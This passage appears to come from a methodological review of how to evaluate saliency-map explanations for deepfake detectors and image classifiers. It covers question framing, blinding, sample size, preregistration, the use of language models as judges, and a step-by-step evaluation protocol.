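Assessors can also disagree because they have different questions in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies these questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Granularity is how broad the category is, as in "Why husky?" compared with "Why dog?" In the paper's example, a map that highlights fur texture makes sense as a reason for choosing husky over shih-tzu but is irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. Assessors therefore need to know which question a map is meant to answer before they can tell whether it is good.

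The question a map answers also determines which faithfulness test is right. An ordinary deletion test follows the score of one class. For a map meant to show why the model prefers class B to class A, Elisha and colleagues delete the highlighted pixels and follow the gap between the two scores, f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>, which should rise if those pixels favoured B. None of their four measures involves people, so we don't yet know whether stating the question improves people's judgement. But it seems very likely to reduce confusion, and it takes only one sentence in the instructions.

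For a detector with a single score, "Why fake?" and "Why fake rather than real?" are nearly the same question, because whatever raises one probability lowers the other. The difference matters when a detector also names the technique. Unnaturally smooth skin may be a reason to call a portrait fake, but it doesn't help much to distinguish a face swap from a fully generated face, whereas a blending line along the jaw does. Assessors of deepfake detectors also need to know whether the map is meant to show where somebody edited the picture or what changed the detector's score. A researcher can test the claim that a map marks the areas that raised the detector's estimate that the picture is fake, but the claim that the map "explains the result" is too vague to test.

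### One quality at a time

Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, asked ten people to choose the explanation of a deepfake that best satisfied five qualities at once: faithfulness, groundedness, correctness, clarity and usefulness. They chose the explanations from the paper's own dataset for 70% of the pictures. Because a single choice covered all five qualities, we can't tell which ones led to this clear preference. People may have chosen the clearest text and assumed it had the other four qualities too.

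Separate questions avoid this problem. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses eight, each with its own scale from 1 to 7. "How clearly is the explanation presented?" is a good question because the assessor's impression is the answer. "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?" isolates faithfulness, but the assessor still has no way to know the answer.

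Van der Waa and colleagues, as summarised in *WebXAII* (2025), recommend using self-reports for subjective matters and behaviour for objective ones, and ideally collecting both to see whether they match. For heatmaps, researchers can ask people whether a map is clear. To measure plausibility, they should have people mark the suspicious areas themselves before seeing the map, and to measure usefulness, they should compare decisions. Self-reports and behaviour often differ. A meta-analysis by Rong and colleagues, summarised in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), found that explanations effectively make users believe they understand a system, but that the effect on trust and satisfaction remains unclear.

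Reusing questions across studies would also help. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none repeated questions from an earlier study. If "trust" scores 3.8 in one study and 3.4 in another, the difference may come only from how the questions were worded.

### What to hide from assessors

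Knowing that a prediction is correct can make its explanation look better. For instance, participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study rejected broken dog classifiers mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. Even so, in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had people score explanations of image classifications next to the predicted label, which was green if right and red if wrong. Some explanations may have scored higher because their labels were green.

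Researchers can't always hide the verdict from assessors. An explanation that mentions blurred teeth reveals it, and assessors need to know the verdict to judge whether a reason supports it. But researchers can nearly always hide whether the verdict was correct. They can also split an explanation into parts and have people judge each part separately. In *Not Every Cue Is Evidence*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave annotators 3,600 pairs of a face image and a single cue, and asked only whether the image supported the cue. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the answer.

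*Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) had three computer vision experts rate explanations only for images that the detector had classified correctly, to measure the explanations separately from the detection. That aim is reasonable, but it limits the claim to explanations of correct verdicts. A moderator also gets explanations of wrong verdicts and doesn't know which ones those are.

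Studies should also hide the name of the explanation method from assessors. In the human ranking for *EviStress* (2026), a study of face forgery detection, assessors compared 100 sets of explanations without knowing which model had written which. In *XAI-Arena*, by contrast, a language model did most of the assessment, and its prompt named the explanation method and the type of model. It gave SHAP the highest marks for faithfulness and logistic regression, which has a reputation for being easy to interpret, the highest for transparency. Those may be sound judgements, or the language model may have repeated claims about SHAP and logistic regression from its training data. Removing the names from the prompt would have helped to show which.

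### Who should judge, and how many

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, found that nearly half of them recruited non-experts through crowdsourcing platforms. Lay people are the right participants for testing a claim about the public, but if the claim is about moderators or fact-checkers, there is no good substitute for recruiting them, even though they are harder to find. Computer vision experts may be better than most people at spotting a rendering flaw, but they can't see what drove a score any more than a moderator can.

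If a task needs a particular skill, it is better to test participants for that skill than to rely on their job titles. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to mathematics problems, and required them to pass a placement test in mathematics and English reading first. It also showed each participant only one of the two versions of any given problem, so that nobody could carry an answer over to the other version. The same precaution suits heatmap studies, because someone who has already seen the real map for a picture will judge the scrambled one differently.

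Many studies are too small to support their conclusions. Studies in the healthcare review averaged 34.5 users. Among the purely quantitative ones, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only 6 of those 21 acknowledged sample size as a limitation. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* describes a survey by Peters and colleagues in which most user studies did not justify their sample size and most generalised beyond their samples.

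*Explanation Navigator* (2026) did better by calculating its sample size before recruiting. It needed about 53 people in each of six conditions, or 318 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, meaning one where the group averages vary a quarter as much as individuals within a group. It recruited 320 people and kept 316 after attention checks.

A calculation like this counts people, but studies of heatmaps also sample pictures, and ratings of the same picture tend to resemble each other. Suppose that 40 people each rate the same 25 maps. If differences between people account for 10% of the variation in ratings, differences between pictures for 20%, and everything else for 70%, the variance of the average rating, as a fraction of the variance of a single rating, is

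0.10/40 + 0.20/25 + 0.70/1000 = 0.0112

The average of the study's 1,000 ratings is only as precise as an average of 89 independent ratings would be. Doubling the number of people raises that equivalent from 89 to only 104, because they still rate the same 25 pictures. Doubling the number of pictures instead raises it to 146. Researchers usually find it easier to recruit more people than to prepare more pictures, but in a case like this the money is better spent on pictures. Comparing each person's ratings of real and scrambled maps takes fewer ratings, because a lenient person is lenient towards both.

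### Deciding in advance

A study that compares three heatmap methods on eight scales makes 24 pairwise comparisons. If the methods did not differ and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level would still be 71%. Preregistration guards against this. Researchers publish the question, main measure, sample size and exclusion rules before they collect the data, so they cannot later pick the most flattering of the 24 results and present it as the one they were looking for.

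*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* preregistered its exclusion rules, and no participant had to be excluded under them. It also planned for the possibility of finding no effect. Failing to find a difference between real and control maps doesn't show that they are equally good, since the study may have been too small to detect one. To claim that one condition is about as good as another, researchers have to name the largest difference they would ignore. This study set that margin at 0.10. If the true difference was close to zero, it had an 89% chance of showing that one condition was at most 0.10 worse than another.

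### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so some researchers now use a language model to rate explanations instead. The model receives the explanation, some context and scoring instructions, and returns a number. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues collected 138,016 ratings from GPT-5.4 this way. To check the model's ratings, researchers have people rate some of the same explanations and measure how well the two sets match. They usually use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both sets put the explanations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

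For *XAI-Arena*, 48 people rated explanations of predictions about one telephone company customer. Their average ratings of four text explanations on eight qualities gave 32 numbers to compare with the model's ratings. *XAI-Arena* reports a correlation of 0.693 and describes it as strong, but pooling the qualities makes that figure hard to interpret. Over the whole study, the model gave explanations an average of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for helping people act. If people also tend to give high marks for clarity and low marks for helping people act, the pooled correlation will be high even when the model and the people disagree about which explanation is clearer.

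For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.000 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability. The researchers rightly call these results exploratory, because each rests on only four explanations, and a random ordering of four items has a 1 in 24 chance of matching a given ranking exactly. They also compared the model's faithfulness ratings with a deletion-type test and found a correlation of −0.127, so the ratings had little to do with how much the output changed when the important features were removed.

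Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used a larger sample and scored each quality separately. They had two of three researchers score each of 192 explanations of image classifications, then compared the average scores with those from a GPT-5 model.

| Quality | Correlation between model and people |
|---|---|
| Mentions everything important in the image | 0.741 |
| Easy to understand | 0.732 |
| Follows the instructions | 0.729 |
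| Distinguishes the class from the alternatives | 0.656 |
| Logically coherent | 0.624 |
| Specific | 0.607 |
| Concise | 0.498 |
| Makes only claims that the image bears out | 0.376 |
| Counts things correctly | 0.234 |

The judge did well on qualities of the text and badly on two that require checking the text against the picture. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues argue that the correlation for unsupported claims was low because most explanations scored close to 5 and left little to rank, not because the judge is unreliable. They may be right, but then the study provides little evidence that the judge can catch an invented flaw, the ability a fact-checker would most want from it. They don't report how well the two people who scored each explanation agreed, so we don't know how high the correlations could have been.

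They also propose a looser measure, which gives full credit for an exact match and 0.75 for a score one point away. It makes the judge look better when scores are close together. If people gave 80% of the explanations a 5 and the rest a 4, a judge that always answered 5 without reading them would score 0.95.

For deepfakes, Kuckreja and colleagues trained a judge model that chose the same explanation as people in 98.9% of pairs. Two experts had labelled 100 pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed (about nine in ten), which removed the pairs that people find hard. The remaining pairs were probably easy, since Qwen-3-VL-235B, a much larger general-purpose model with no special training, matched the experts in 99.4% of them.

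More careful calibration would not solve a deeper problem, which is that the human judgements may themselves be poor. A language model that reproduced every answer of the assessors who accepted 78% of the real maps and 74% of the scrambled ones would agree with them perfectly, but its d′ would be only 0.13. It would pass a validation study based on agreement and then apply the same poor judgement to a million maps.

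Written references can be just as faulty. Many detectors learn to repeat the written cues that come with collections of manipulated faces. Zhou and colleagues checked these cues in six collections, and annotators found that the images supported only 21% to 51% of them, depending on the collection. The cues describe how the fake was made, which often leaves no visible traces at the resolution of the available images. A judge that rewards explanations for matching these references will therefore reward detectors for describing traces that aren't visible.

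The remedy is to give the model the same test as the people. It can judge unlabelled real, scrambled and control maps, and researchers can calculate its d′ directly. This takes few resources and doesn't depend on human ratings being right.

### A protocol in order

The steps below start with the detector and end with people's decisions, because a fault in an early step can invalidate all the later ones. Each step supports only its own claim.

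1. Check the detector for shortcuts. Put real and fake pictures through the same resizing and file conversion and test the detector again, then try it on the unedited background alone. In the case of the politician's edited mouth, this is where the reliance on compression would come to light. If the detector passes, the researcher can claim that the shortcuts tested do not explain its accuracy, though others might.
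2. Write down which question the map answers, along with the main measure, the sample size and the exclusion rules, and register the plan. This proves nothing about the map, but it lets readers treat the later results as a test instead of the best of many attempts.
3. Test the maps on the detector. Compare deletion in the map's order with a random order and a central blob, use more than one filler, and check that the map changes when only the layers that learned to recognise fakes are scrambled. A map that passes marks regions that influence this detector's score more than the control regions do.
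4. Where tampering masks exist, compare the maps with them, again alongside a control map. A clear win over the control shows that the maps can locate edits of this kind. It does not show why the detector gave its score.
5. Have several assessors judge a trial set independently and correct their agreement for chance. If it is low, rewrite the instructions and try again with new maps. Good agreement shows that people apply the scale consistently.
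6. Mix in several kinds of wrong map and calculate d′ for each. A high score shows that these assessors can recognise those kinds of wrong map. If the score is near zero, their approval is evidence only of how the maps come across.
7. Ask the intended users whether the maps are clear, on a scale of its own. High ratings show that the maps are acceptable to that audience.
8. Randomly assign people to see the verdict alone, the verdict with the real map, or the verdict with a control map, and have them decide whether each picture is fake. Report the results separately for real and fake pictures and for right and wrong verdicts. If the group with the real map does better than both of the others, the researcher can claim that the information in the map helps people like these with this task. If it beats only the group without a map, the gain may have come from taking a second look at the picture.
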